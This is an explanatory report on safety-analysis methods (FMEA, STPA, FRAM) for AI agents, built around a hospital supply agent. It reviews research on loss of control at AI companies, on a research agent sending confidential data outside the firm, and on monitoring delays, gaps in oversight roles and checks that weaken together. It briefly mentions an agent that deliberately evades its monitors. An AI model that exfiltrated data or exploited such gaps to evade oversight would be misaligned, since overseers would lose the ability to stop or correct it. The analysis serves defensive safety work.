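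The ranges are also judgements, and a confident team may make them too narrow. Using ranges doesn't fix the problems with multiplying the ratings. Trials can at least provide a defensible upper end for likelihood. If there is no evidence at all, the range is 1 to 10, which is equivalent to leaving the rating blank but makes the lack of evidence clear.

When a failure could kill a patient, the team should use the upper end of the range, as Mercolli and colleagues did for their imaging model's detectability. At the hospital, the emergency drug would keep its detectability rating of 10 until somebody has tested whether the pharmacist notices the failure.

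## Systems-theoretic process analysis of an agent, step by step

Severity, likelihood and detectability describe failures, but the cancelled catheter order involved no failure. Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) can handle such cases because analysts start by working out who or what keeps the system in a safe state, what commands it gives, and when those commands would be dangerous.

### Accidents as a problem of control

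Traditional methods divide a system into parts, study each part and combine the results. Leveson and Thomas point out that this works only if the parts operate independently, behave the same alone as together, and are not subject to feedback loops. The supply agent breaks the last condition because every order it places changes the stock figures it reads later. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, similarly objects that HAZOP, fault trees and standard probabilistic risk assessment rely on incomplete assumptions about the causes of accidents.

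STAMP, the accident model behind STPA, treats safety as keeping a process within limits. A controller is a person, organisation or program that makes decisions to achieve a goal. It sends commands, called control actions, to the process it controls and receives feedback about the results. It chooses each command using a control algorithm (its rule for making decisions) and a process model (its representation of the process's current state). If either is wrong, the controller can give a harmful command even when no component has failed.

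Leveson and Thomas describe a flight simulator at the University of Graz whose rudder pedals kept breaking, although the same pedals lasted in the real aircraft. A real aircraft dips its nose slightly as it comes to a stop, but the simulator's software left this movement out. Without that feedback, pilots braked harder and longer than necessary. The best solution was to correct the software, though an engineer looking only at the pedals might have ordered stronger ones.

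A language model has no separate component for its decision rule or its process model. An analyst can read the stock figures in the agent's task record, but has to infer from its behaviour how the agent uses them. STPA analysts have long included people as controllers despite the same difficulty.

### Losses and hazards

In the first stage, the team starts with the four losses on the hospital's list and describes the system states that could lead to them. It then turns each state into a safety constraint, a condition the system must maintain.

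| Hazard | Loss | Safety constraint |
|---|---|---|
| H1: Stock and expected deliveries of an item don't cover what patients may need | L1, harm from a shortage | Stock and expected deliveries must cover what patients may need |
| H2: The shelves hold recalled or expired products | L2, harm from such a product | The shelves must hold no recalled or expired products |
| H3: The ward has more of an item than it can use before it expires | L3, wasted money | The ward must not hold more than it can use in time |
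| H4: A message to a supplier contains confidential information | L4, a leak | Messages to suppliers must contain no confidential information |

"The database omits a storeroom" is a cause, so it does not belong in the first column. Leveson and Thomas advise describing the state of the whole system, since naming a component this early makes other causes easy to overlook. They also suggest listing no more than about seven to ten hazards and avoiding the word "unsafe", because it leaves the dangerous condition undefined.

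A second kind of constraint applies once a hazard has occurred. For H1, one such constraint could be that staff must learn of the gap early enough for a delivery to arrive in time.

The constraints for H1 and H3 conflict when a patient may urgently need a drug that usually expires unused. Writing the two constraints side by side makes the conflict easy to see, but STPA doesn't resolve it. The ward manager has already ranked shortages above waste, so H1 takes priority.

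### The control structure

In the second stage, the team draws the controllers in order of authority, with commands going down and feedback coming up. It includes the pharmacist's approval step but keeps the agent's original instruction.

The ward manager, at the top, writes the instruction, answers the agent's questions and can stop the agent. The pharmacist has authority only over cancellations, and approves or rejects each one. Below them, the agent places orders, cancels standing orders and emails suppliers. The ordering system carries out the agent's orders and holds each cancellation until the pharmacist responds. The ward's supplies, including both storerooms and the deliveries on their way, are at the bottom and are the process that all of them are trying to control.

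The agent receives feedback in the form of order confirmations, delivery dates and the stock count for the connected shelves. The pharmacist receives approval requests with figures from the same count. The ward manager receives the agent's questions and checks the stock data once a week. Nurses change the process whenever they take an item, but no controller in the diagram can influence which storeroom they use.

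The diagram shows who can instruct whom, without assuming that anyone obeys. An arrow from the manager to the agent means only that the manager can send an instruction. The later stages examine what happens if the agent doesn't follow it.

Leveson and Thomas work out the necessary feedback from each controller's responsibilities. For the hospital, part of the result looks like this:

| Controller and responsibility | What it needs to know | Feedback available |
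|---|---|---|
| Agent: order enough catheters | Stock and use across the whole ward | Connected shelves only |
| Agent: avoid recalled products | Current recalls | None |
| Pharmacist: reject dangerous cancellations | Whether patients still need the item | Connected shelves only, through the request |
| Ward manager: notice a coming shortage | Stock and use across the whole ward | Connected shelves only, once a week |

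The team has found two problems before examining any commands. The agent has no source of recall notices, and three controllers that appear to check one another all depend on the same count.

A HAZOP team could miss these gaps because a missing input doesn't appear on its diagram. The middle column prompts the team to look for missing inputs, but it helps only if somebody knows enough to write "across the whole ward". A team that thought the ward had one storeroom would write "stock on the shelves" and find nothing missing.

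### Unsafe control actions

In the third stage, the analyst considers four ways each command could lead to a hazard. The controller may fail to give it, give it when it is harmful, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stop it too soon or continue it too long.

The table applies the four types to two of the agent's actions. Strictly speaking, a question to the ward manager is feedback, because the agent has no authority over the manager. But the agent decides whether and when to ask, so the four types still fit. Leveson and Thomas note that confusing control with feedback rarely affects the results much, since the fourth stage examines missing and late feedback anyway.

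| Type | Cancel a standing order | Ask the ward manager |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The agent doesn't cancel the order for a product that the manufacturer has recalled (H2) | The agent doesn't ask before cancelling an order when its data omit part of the stock (H1) |
| Given | The agent cancels the catheter order while the ward uses 12 a day and has no other supply on the way (H1) | The agent asks about routine orders while an urgent question about a critical item is waiting (H1) |
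| Wrong time or order | The agent cancels one supplier's order before another has accepted the replacement (H1) | The agent first asks whether to reorder catheters when fewer than 36 are left (H1) |
| Wrong duration | The agent keeps cutting orders after a month in which nothing has expired (H1) | The agent holds back an order while waiting for an answer, until a delivery can no longer arrive in time (H1) |

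The figure of 36 catheters is three days' use, which is how long the supplier takes to deliver.

Leveson and Thomas apply the fourth type only to continuous actions, and a single cancellation has no duration. So the table entry groups a month of cancellations into one continuous action, "cutting orders". Their method allows this because analysts can begin with a broad action, such as an aircraft's climb, and break it down later. Grouping is useful for an agent with a long plan because each cancellation may look reasonable when the whole series does not.

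Every entry has a controller, a type, an action, a context and a link to a hazard. The context must describe the true state of the ward, such as "while the ward uses 12 a day". It should not be "when the agent wrongly believes that use has fallen", because that assumes one explanation before the team has looked for others.

Existing safeguards don't remove an entry either. STPA is a worst-case method, and the pharmacist might be absent, rushed or misinformed.

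Leveson and Thomas call the four types provably complete. That claim covers the ways a command can be unsafe, but not the contexts, which the team must still identify. A command that includes a quantity also needs more than one entry, since an order can be too small or too large.

The method works for ordinary software actions too. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applies it to a safety analysis tool whose controllers include a language model, checking software and an on-call engineer. It finds hazards such as an unlogged call to the model and a report emailed with known errors still in it.

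The team can now reverse each entry to get a rule for the controller. For example, the agent must not cancel the standing order for catheters while the ward needs them and has no other supply on the way. The agent can't follow this rule yet because it has no reliable measure of what the ward needs.

### Following one loss scenario

The fourth stage explains why an unsafe control action would happen. The controller itself may break down, its decision rule may be inadequate, another controller may give it an unsafe command, or its process model may be wrong. For the cancelled catheter order, the team works backwards and arrives at this sequence:

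1. The nurses start taking 10 of the ward's 12 daily catheters from the unconnected storeroom.
2. The database records a use of 2 a day, which is accurate for the connected shelves.
3. The agent's process model now has the ward using 2 a day and holding 45 days' supply.
4. Following the instruction to "cut waste", the agent treats low use as a sign of waste and proposes to cancel the standing order.
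5. The pharmacist sees 45 days' supply and approves.
6. The unconnected storeroom runs empty, and use of the connected shelves returns to 12 a day with no delivery on the way.

All the signals in this sequence are correct. Leveson and Thomas give a similar example from aircraft brakes. A sensor correctly reports that a wheel has stopped turning, but the wheel has locked and the aircraft is still moving. A controller that uses wheel speed as a measure of aircraft speed then treats the aircraft as stopped.

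The FMEA worksheet also recorded the uncounted storeroom, but only as one cause in one row. Leveson and Thomas warn against listing causes separately, because analysts can overlook how they combine. In the sequence, the incomplete count matters because the agent treats low use as waste and because the pharmacist relies on the same count.

The team can now write a more specific constraint: nobody may cancel a standing order based on a usage figure that leaves out any place the ward keeps the item. The constraint deliberately leaves the solution open, so the hospital could connect the storeroom, have staff count both storerooms each week, or take catheters out of the agent's control. Software in the ordering system could then enforce the constraint.

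Staff would need to count the catheters twice, because a single count gives the stock but not the rate of use. Suppose the connected shelves hold 90 catheters and the other storeroom holds 300, for a total of 390. A week later, with no deliveries, staff count 76 and 230, for a total of 306. The ward has used 84 in seven days, or 12 a day. The database alone would show only the 14 that left the connected shelves.

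Hazards can also arise when a controller gives a safe command that has no effect. The agent might order catheters from a new supplier, receive a confirmation and then cancel the old order, but the new supplier has run out and never ships them. According to Leveson and Thomas, a common flaw in decision rules is to assume that an earlier command worked, especially when no feedback confirms it.

Bellay and colleagues provide further prompts for this stage, although they don't carry out an STPA. They match each of the "dirty dozen", 12 causes of human error from aircraft maintenance, with an equivalent in agents. Fatigue becomes having more context than the agent can process, lack of knowledge becomes missing or outdated reference information, and norms become habits implicit in the model that conflict with the organisation's policies. Such a habit could explain the emergency drug case, if the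 model applies the ordinary business meaning of "waste" in a hospital.

The paper also distinguishes between blaming and retraining the individual after an error, which for an agent means modifying the model, and changing the system around it, including the information it receives and the actions it can take. Bellay and colleagues want more attention to the second response. The catheter example supports their case, since a better model would still receive a figure of 2 a day. But the paper is a short set of proposals with no experiment, and it cites unpublished observations for two of the weaknesses it describes. The list is therefore more useful for suggesting causes than for judging how common they are.

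### Where the three difficulties enter

A vague goal appears in the analysis as a flaw in the agent's decision rule. The team can test for this by imagining that the agent has perfect information. An agent that knew how much of the emergency drug the ward had, and how rarely patients needed it, might still cancel the order as waste. More data would not prevent this, so the hospital has to change the rule.

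Systems-theoretic process analysis treats a missing input as absent feedback, which leaves the agent's process model wrong. Here the team instead imagines that the agent has a perfect rule, which would still fail if the agent applied it to the wrong usage figure. The hospital has to supply the missing information or stop the agent from acting without it.

A long plan mainly leads the agent to act at the wrong time or for the wrong duration. The agent may cancel an order before the replacement is certain, or keep making cuts that made sense in the first week. A decision rule can also become inadequate when the process changes, as when the nurses switch storerooms.

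All three difficulties contribute to the catheter scenario. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) similarly attributes many loss scenarios to flawed process models or inadequate control algorithms. These two causes are harder to tell apart in a language model than in a brake controller. If the agent cancels an order after reading both storeroom counts, the team may not be able to tell whether it ignored one figure or considered the total excessive. The team could vary the figures and the wording of the goal separately to see which changes the decision.

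### An STPA of an internal research agent

Simon Mylius worked through the four stages for a more powerful agent in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*. The agent writes code and runs experiments inside an AI company, with access to confidential research. Nobody knows whether it is trustworthy, so other models and a human auditor check its work. The scenario comes from an earlier paper that sketched a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe.

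Mylius treats the whole company as the system and leaves the public internet outside the boundary. The analysis covers the agent's use but not the testing beforehand. It lists six losses to the company, including stolen intellectual property, lost productivity and legal violations. Mylius takes 18 hazards from an existing threat model, shows four of them and analyses one, in which the agent sends sensitive data outside the company. Mylius then traces the causes of four unsafe control actions, which were chosen to show a range of scenarios, not because they were the most important.

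The causes fall into five groups:

| Kind of cause | Example |
|---|---|
| Human | The design wrongly assumes that the auditor's judgement is always reliable |
| Organisational | Security staff lack the authority to enforce a shutdown |
| Operational | Pressure to finish research conflicts with security procedures |
| Technical | A bug prevents a memory reset from working |
| Feedback | Nobody can confirm that the reset worked |

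Tests of the agent alone would probably miss the first three. The hospital could have an organisational problem of the same kind if the ward manager was formally allowed to stop the agent but had to meet a savings target that depended on keeping it running.

The analysis departs from the handbook in two ways that affect the results. The four published hazards all begin with "LLM agent", although Leveson and Thomas advise against naming a component in a hazard. A hazard worded as "sensitive data reaches people outside the company" would also cover an employee who emails the code by mistake. The analysis also lists the failed memory reset as an unsafe control action, but the command was correct and didn't work, so under the handbook it belongs in the fourth stage. This second departure matters less because the team would find the same problem either way.

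Mylius acknowledges that companies may find STPA slow, costly and subjective, and may lack people who know it. On subjectivity, Mylius argues that expert judgement may be the best available method when data are scarce and the possible harm is severe. Mylius also accepts that other systematic methods might find the same causes, and recommends a trial on a real system with information from its developers.

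Without such a trial, the paper shows only that analysts can apply STPA to an agent, not how much they gain from it. Mylius found causes that the earlier safety case had not spelled out, but that safety case was a sketch and was not presented as complete, so it is easy to improve on.

### The person in charge of the agent

The supply agent controls the ward's stock, and the ward manager has to control the agent. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) study this second relationship in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*. They place a human controller above a process that contains an AI system, then list how control could fail at each part of the loop. Analysts can use the list as prompts in the fourth stage of STPA.

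Several of the prompts fit the ward manager:

- The manager is too slow. The agent takes about 70 actions between weekly checks, so the manager may have to predict problems instead of reacting to them.
- The manager depends on the agent. If nobody on the ward remembers how to do the ordering, the manager may hesitate to stop the agent even when stopping it is clearly right.
- The manager relaxes too early. After three quiet months, weekly checks may seem unnecessary, although the ward may only have been lucky.
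- The manager has the wrong process model. The manager may overestimate what the agent can do, or assume that the ward still works as it did when the hospital tested the agent.

The manager's unsafe control actions, such as failing to stop the agent or stopping the weekly checks too soon, need their own constraints. An analysis that treated the manager only as a safeguard would omit these actions.

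Barrett and colleagues arrange their list so that it can be used in two directions. Someone responsible for a particular system can start from a hazard and look for its causes, while someone designing regulation can start from a property of AI and look for the hazards it contributes to. Barrett and colleagues also recommend regular audits and controls on changes, because a control structure can weaken for a long time before anything goes wrong.

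They tested the list on one invented case, in which an intelligence agency uses an agent to search chat messages for bomb threats. They report that the list was easy to apply and that many of its rows were relevant. This is limited support, since they wrote both the list and the case and did not compare the list with any other method. They also leave out automated AI controllers and interactions among several agents. A hospital would therefore need their prompts for the manager's control of the agent and an ordinary STPA for the agent's control of the stock.

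### Why STPA gives no likelihood

At the end of the fourth stage, the team has a list of scenarios and constraints. By design, the list doesn't include how often each scenario will happen. Leveson and Thomas argue that nobody can know the probability of a hazard before the detailed design exists or, for systems with a lot of software, even afterwards. Past records are little help when the new system differs from the old one. They also cite psychological research showing that people are very bad at estimating the likelihood of unusual events.

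They add that they have seen teams on real projects wrongly dismiss hazards as marginal or extremely unlikely, even when STPA found reasonable ways for them to happen. If a team gives the storeroom scenario a low likelihood at the first meeting, it may never investigate how often the nurses use the other storeroom.

Leveson, in *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA*, calls likelihood "impossible to predict with any accuracy" and notes that a system's use can change even when its design doesn't. But "impossible" is too strong for some of the hospital's questions. Observing the nurses for a week or running independent trials can help the hospital choose what to fix first, but neither can show that a dangerous failure is rare enough to ignore.

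Researchers close to STPA have also looked for alternatives to likelihood. *A systems approach to risk management through leading safety indicators* proposes judging whether a scenario is plausible, which should reduce bias because people do not have to estimate a frequency. *A System Theoretic Approach to Risk* (2021), a thesis that Leveson supervised, uses the effectiveness of safeguards as a stand-in for probability and offers an alternative to the MIL-STD-882E matrix. On that basis, the catheter scenario would rank high because neither the pharmacist nor the manager would notice the problem. The scenario in which the agent cancels an emergency drug would rank much lower because software prevents the cancellation.

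### Three ways to rank the results

The simplest way to rank the scenarios is by the losses they could lead to. Each scenario traces back through an unsafe control action and a hazard to at least one loss, so the team only has to rank the losses. Scenarios that could harm a patient then come before those that only waste money. The team doesn't need to estimate likelihood, and a scenario that could kill a patient ranks above a common nuisance even if it is rare.

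It also leaves many ties. The emergency drug and catheter scenarios both lead to L1, as will a large share of all scenarios in a hospital. The team could divide L1 into death and delayed treatment, which would put the emergency drug first, but scenarios within each group would still be tied.

Expert judgement can break the ties. *Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations based on STPA* (2025), a study of electric aircraft that take off vertically, ranks unsafe control actions by the severity of the linked loss, the controller's position in the control structure, and a score from subject experts. The experts consider operational disruption, criticality, detectability, effects on other people and likelihood. The results go into a matrix with five levels, from very low to very high.

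The controller's position is a useful addition for agents. If the team gives more weight to controllers near the top, the ward manager's vague instruction will rank above any single cancellation, which makes sense because the instruction affects every decision the agent makes. The expert score is harder to defend because it brings back the likelihood estimates that Leveson considers unreliable. *A Structured Framework for Prioritizing Unsafe Control Actions in STPA* (2025), which sets out the ranking method, concedes that there is no scientifically definitive way to rank STPA results and that testing the method in practice is therefore crucial.

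The remaining option is to move the scenarios into an FMEA worksheet. The unsafe control action becomes the failure mode, the scenario becomes the cause, and the hazard and loss become the effect. The team can then rate severity, likelihood and detectability as before.

The scenario can make those ratings more accurate. The sequence contains no check that would catch the storeroom failure in time, so the team has good reason to raise its detectability rating from 7 to 9. With severity and likelihood still at 6 each, the risk priority number rises from 252 to 6 × 6 × 9 = 324. The storeroom then ranks above the emergency drug, which scores 9 × 3 × 10 = 270 as long as nobody has tested the pharmacist.

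But the ranking now depends on how finely the team divides its scenarios. Suppose it finds three separate reasons for cancelling the catheter order and gives each its own row with a likelihood of 4. Each row scores 6 × 4 × 9 = 216, and all three rank below the emergency drug, although the danger to the ward hasn't changed. The team can avoid this by keeping one row for each unsafe control action, rating its likelihood from all causes together, and listing the scenarios underneath.

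It makes sense for the hospital to rank scenarios by loss first and use the FMEA ratings only to order those within the same group. The ratings would then determine whether the emergency drug or the catheters came first, but both would stay above duplicate orders, however many there were.

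## Plans that run for days: accumulated error, delay and drift

The hospital's supply agent takes about 300 actions in a month, but a row in an FMEA worksheet usually describes only one. A failure that is rare in any single action can be likely over the whole run. A long run gives staff more time to catch mistakes, but this helps only if a warning reaches them before the harm occurs, and their checks can get worse over the same period.

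### From one action to a month

If each action goes wrong with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that n actions all go right is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one error is therefore 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose the supply agent makes one harmful error in 1,000 actions, so p = 0.001. Over a month of 300 actions, the risk of at least one harmful error is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 26 per cent. A check that catches nine errors in ten lowers p to 0.0001 and the monthly risk to about 3 per cent.

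| Period | Actions | Risk without a check | Risk with the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 10 | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| One week | 70 | 6.8% | 0.7% |
| One month | 300 | 25.9% | 3.0% |
| One year | 3,600 | 97.3% | 30.2% |

The team can also work backwards from the risk it is willing to accept. To keep the monthly risk below 1 per cent without a check, the agent could make no more than one harmful error in about 30,000 actions. Even 300 trials without an error could not show this, because that result would still be consistent with an error rate of 1 per cent. At that rate, the agent has a 95 per cent chance of making at least one error in its next 300 actions.

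A risk calculation has to count only the actions that could cause the loss. If one cancellation in 100 is dangerous, the chance of at least one dangerous cancellation among the agent's 12 monthly cancellations is 1 − 0.99¹², or about 11 per cent. A team that applied the same rate to all 300 actions would overestimate the risk at 95 per cent.

### When the formula is wrong

Errors often share a cause. Suppose the nurses switch storerooms in one month out of 20, and the agent gets 2 per cent of its actions wrong in that month and none wrong in the others. The average is still one error in 1,000 actions, but the chance of any error in a given month is now about 5 per cent instead of 26, and a bad month has about six errors. If the check relies on the same stock data as the agent, it will miss all six, and the monthly risk will stay at 5 per cent instead of falling to 3.

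An agent may also repair its own errors. If it corrects half of them before they do harm, the monthly risk falls from 26 to 14 per cent. But *The Ineliminable Anchor* warns that prompting a model to reconsider its answers can spoil correct ones, and recommends that evaluators count both repairs and spoiled answers. Suppose the supply agent re-examines all 300 actions, repairs 80 per cent of its errors and spoils one correct action in 2,000. The repairs remove 0.24 expected errors and the re-examination adds 0.15, so the expected number falls only from 0.30 to 0.21.

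Early errors are the hardest to fit into the formula. If the agent settles on a wrong meaning of "waste" on the first day, every later cancellation follows from that choice and none of them looks like a new mistake. Errors can also make further errors more likely. *The Ineliminable Anchor* describes experiments in which earlier errors raised the error rate at later steps in models that answered without reasoning first. Qwen3, when it reasoned before answering, was still relatively accurate at the hundredth turn. If the supply agent's error rate rose tenfold after its first error, the chance of at least one error would still be 26 per cent, but a run that had a first error would average about one and a half more.

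### Time horizons and the half-life argument

The formula also requires the error rate to stay the same from the first action to the last. The best-known data on this come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the length of a task as the time a human expert needs to complete it. METR fits a curve to each agent's results to show how its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50 per cent horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50 per cent success rate. The 80 per cent horizon, which is shorter, is defined in the same way.

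Both horizons measure tasks by how long they take a person, not by how long an agent can work alone, and agents usually finish several times faster. An agent with a 50 per cent horizon of two hours can also have very different chances of success on different two-hour tasks. GPT-5 had a 50 per cent horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

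The hospital can't get its own error rate from these figures. METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, so they lack the gaps that make the supply agent hard to analyse. METR also counts 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, and much of the supply agent's month is likewise a series of short, unrelated tasks, such as ordering gloves and then gauze. But the figures can help test whether agents fail at a constant rate as a single connected task gets longer.

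Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that agents' success rates have a half-life. If an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, measured by how long the task would take a human, its success rate falls exponentially with the task's length. An agent that succeeds on half of one-hour tasks would then succeed on a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. This is the same formula as before, with minutes in place of actions. Ord suggested that long tasks consist of many steps, that failing any one of them fails the task, and that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

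We can check this idea. If the rate is constant, the 80 per cent horizon should be 0.322 (ln 0.8 ÷ ln 0.5) times the 50 per cent horizon.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted | 80% horizon measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, figures from 2025 | 59 minutes | 19 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, figures from March 2026 | 55 minutes | 18 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | At least 16 hours | At least 5 hours 9 minutes | 3 hours 6 minutes |

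For the older model, the measured figure is below the prediction in one analysis and above it in the other, so these data can't settle the question. The gap is much larger for Claude Mythos Preview, but METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or longer (METR, 2026). The 80 per cent figure is well within the range the tasks cover, and it would fit a constant rate if the true 50 per cent horizon were about 9 hours 40 minutes.

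### Whether agents get safer as they go

If the 16-hour figure is roughly right, the failure rate appears to fall as a task goes on. Ord came to this view in February 2026 after seeing a new analysis of METR's data. The analysis used a Weibull curve, in which the chance of success on a task of length t is exp(−(t/λ)ᵏ). Here λ sets the timescale, and the failure rate falls over time if k is below 1, stays constant if k is 1, and rises if k is above 1. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* reports k values of about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans.

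The choice of curve matters most when an agent has to be very reliable. For an agent with a 50 per cent horizon of 16 hours, a constant rate gives a 99 per cent horizon of about 14 minutes, while a Weibull curve with k = 0.6 gives about 50 seconds. Ord notes that METR's type of curve fits slightly better than the Weibull but gives 99 per cent horizons about 20 times as long, and concludes that these horizons are "deeply uncertain".

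An agent's average failure rate across many tasks can fall from hour to hour even if the agent gets no safer during any one of them. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 1 per cent chance of failure in each hour, and half are hard, with a 50 per cent chance. The average failure rate is 25.5 per cent in the first hour, 17 per cent in the second and 11 per cent in the third. It falls because the agent fails most of the hard tasks early, which leaves mainly easy ones. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to the original paper.

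*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that curves of this kind can't rule out a failure rate that rises within each task, however accurately researchers measure them. Zhao gets around this by running the same task repeatedly. If the rate is constant, an agent is as likely to succeed in two runs of a one-hour task as in one run of a two-hour task. If the rate falls during a task, the second hour of the longer task is easier than the first, so two successes at the shorter task are less likely than one at the longer. If the rate rises, the two successes are more likely.

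Zhao applied this test to two public releases of METR's data and found no clear evidence of a falling rate for any model. For all five leading models in the older release, pairs of runs from different batches pointed to a rising rate. In the main analysis of the newer release, nine out of ten leading models appeared to have a rising rate, but none did when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed with real people.

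The test also depends on assumptions that the data can't confirm. Repeated runs must be independent, and the mix of easy and hard tasks must be the same at every length. A four-hour task must behave like a two-hour task that goes on for longer. If long tasks are harder in ways that human working time doesn't capture, the failure rate will seem to rise even though the agent doesn't get worse as it works. Zhao suggests testing agents on the same task at several lengths to separate these explanations.

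The hospital therefore has no good reason to assume that the agent's later actions are safer. The team can reasonably start with a constant error rate, then test how much the monthly risk changes under other assumptions. The risk is 20 per cent if the error rate halves from 0.001 after the first 150 actions, and 36 per cent if it doubles.

### Newer measurements

METR's results have become harder to interpret as agents succeed on more of its tasks. In March 2026, METR reported that correcting a modelling mistake had lowered recent models' 50 per cent horizons by up to 20 per cent (METR, 2026). In a LessWrong post, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error in the human completion times, if as large as the usual difference between people, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by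 less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, so the trend is more reliable than any single horizon estimate.

METR published a larger update in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also describes these capabilities as getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and found models weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Deciding what counts as waste on a ward also takes judgement, so a long time horizon in programming is weak evidence that an agent can make that decision.

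Agents may also improve more slowly in real work than in tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's trend with OpenAI's data on its own research tasks. From June to October, the 80 per cent horizon on those tasks grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

### When the alarm comes too late

Even a perfect check is useless unless staff can notice the problem, decide what to do and act before the damage becomes irreversible.

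The table compares three of the supply agent's errors by the chance that staff learn of each one in time. The figures hold if a supplier ships four hours after an order arrives, errors happen at random times, and every review detects the error.

| Error | Time to undo it | Alarm after 30 minutes | Daily review | Weekly review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential email to a supplier | None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
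| Duplicate order | 4 hours | 100% | 17% | 2% |
| Cancelled catheter order | 4.5 days | 100% | 100% | 64% |

Only a check before the email goes out can prevent the leak. For the catheters, a weekly review looks tolerable only if the team ignores the time people need to respond. If the manager finds the problem on a Friday evening and nobody can reinstate the order until Sunday evening, two of the 4.5 days are gone. If every response took that long, a weekly review would be early enough in only 36 per cent of cases.

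The agent's speed also matters. It averages ten actions a day, so it will usually do little in the 30 minutes before an alarm. But if it acted in a burst, at 30 seconds per action, it could reorganise the ward's entire stock in two and a half hours, using 300 actions. It would take 60 of those actions before an alarm arrived at 30 minutes, and would usually finish all 300 before the next daily review.

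### A coding agent inside an AI company

The 30-minute delay is the figure OpenAI reports for monitoring reviews of the coding agents its own staff use. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* treats this delay as one of the limits on human control. In that paper, Carlucci and colleagues analyse a generic AI company whose agent can change the company's code. They define loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably limit, audit, reverse or stop the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm.

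They assume the company already has safeguards, including automated monitoring, human review of code, restricted environments for some agents and a way for staff to report concerns. They then apply three methods to find the risks that remain.

They use STPA to identify eight hazards and examine in detail one where the safeguards don't match what the agent can do. In one unsafe control action, the safety team orders an agent to shut down after it has produced harmful output. The team might recognise the need to act but lose time getting approval, or the warning might sit in a queue. The command could come too late even if every part of the system worked as designed.

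The second method, systems-theoretic early concept analysis (STECA), starts from a document that describes how an organisation intends to run a system. Analysts check whether every control has somebody in charge, a defined responsibility and a source of feedback. AI companies don't publish such a document, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one from published safety policies, risk reports and laws. They then looked for evidence of whether each requirement was met in practice, and marked the requirement as supported, violated or unknown.

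The analysis produced about 50 findings about completeness and consistency. The public documents describe monitoring and access controls in some detail, but are much less specific about who manages them:

- Four kinds of control have no named person or team to carry them out. They include assessing catastrophic risks and pausing or restricting the agent.
- Four enforcement mechanisms, such as the list of commands an agent may run, have no named owner for the policy behind them. A reviewer can reject a single bad change, but nobody is responsible for noticing that the policy has gradually become too loose.
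- One named official can allow wider use of a model before a full audit, but no named official has the matching power to narrow it.

The companies may have people in all these roles without saying so publicly, and Carlucci and colleagues don't claim otherwise. At the hospital, the team could apply the same test to the list of emergency drugs that the agent isn't allowed to cancel. If no one has the job of updating the list, the ordering software will keep enforcing it after it is out of date.

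### How checks get worse together

Analysts use the functional resonance analysis method (FRAM) for cases where nothing fails and the controls work as designed. They describe a system as a set of activities and record what each one needs, what it produces, and what limits its timing and operation. They then look for ways ordinary variation in several activities could combine to cause harm.

Carlucci and colleagues model six activities: writing software with the agent, generating code, adding it to the company's systems, monitoring the agent, providing computing equipment and setting policies. They find four patterns of decline, each with a likely counterpart at the hospital.

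| Pattern | At the AI company | Possible counterpart at the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated drift | Exceptions accumulate, staff remove quiet alarms, and reviewers face more code | The manager skips checks while the pharmacist approves requests faster |
| Model replacement | A new model behaves differently, but the monitoring still suits the old one | The supplier updates the agent's model overnight |
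| Saturation | The agent's code and tests become the standard for judging its later work | Past orders under the agent become the measure of normal use |
| Anchored review | A reviewer reads the agent's explanation before or alongside the code | The pharmacist reads why a drug is "waste" before checking its history |

Correlated drift undermines the earlier arithmetic most. Suppose two independent checks each miss one error in ten, so one in 100 gets past both. After several quiet months, each check misses three in ten, and nine errors in 100 get through, although neither check has stopped working. The same pressures, such as heavy workloads and growing trust in the agent, tend to weaken both checks at once.

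Saturation could make the catheter problem permanent. If the agent orders too few catheters for six months, staff may ration them and recorded use will fall. The next order will then look normal to anyone who compares it with the last six months.

Analysts using FRAM normally assume that people's behaviour varies and that technology is fairly consistent. Carlucci and colleagues had to override this assumption for the agent because a language model's behaviour varies too. They suggest that the method may need a formal extension for functions that are neither human nor traditional technology. They kept FRAM's assumption that everyone is doing their best under imperfect conditions. An agent that deliberately evaded its monitors would violate this assumption, so the four patterns don't cover that case.

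They also discarded two patterns. One, in which information leaked as a side effect of ordinary work, was unrealistic given the safeguards they assumed. The other turned out to be routine software maintenance. Language models suggested some of the candidate patterns and loss scenarios. Carlucci and colleagues warn that this may have influenced what they considered and doesn't guarantee complete coverage.

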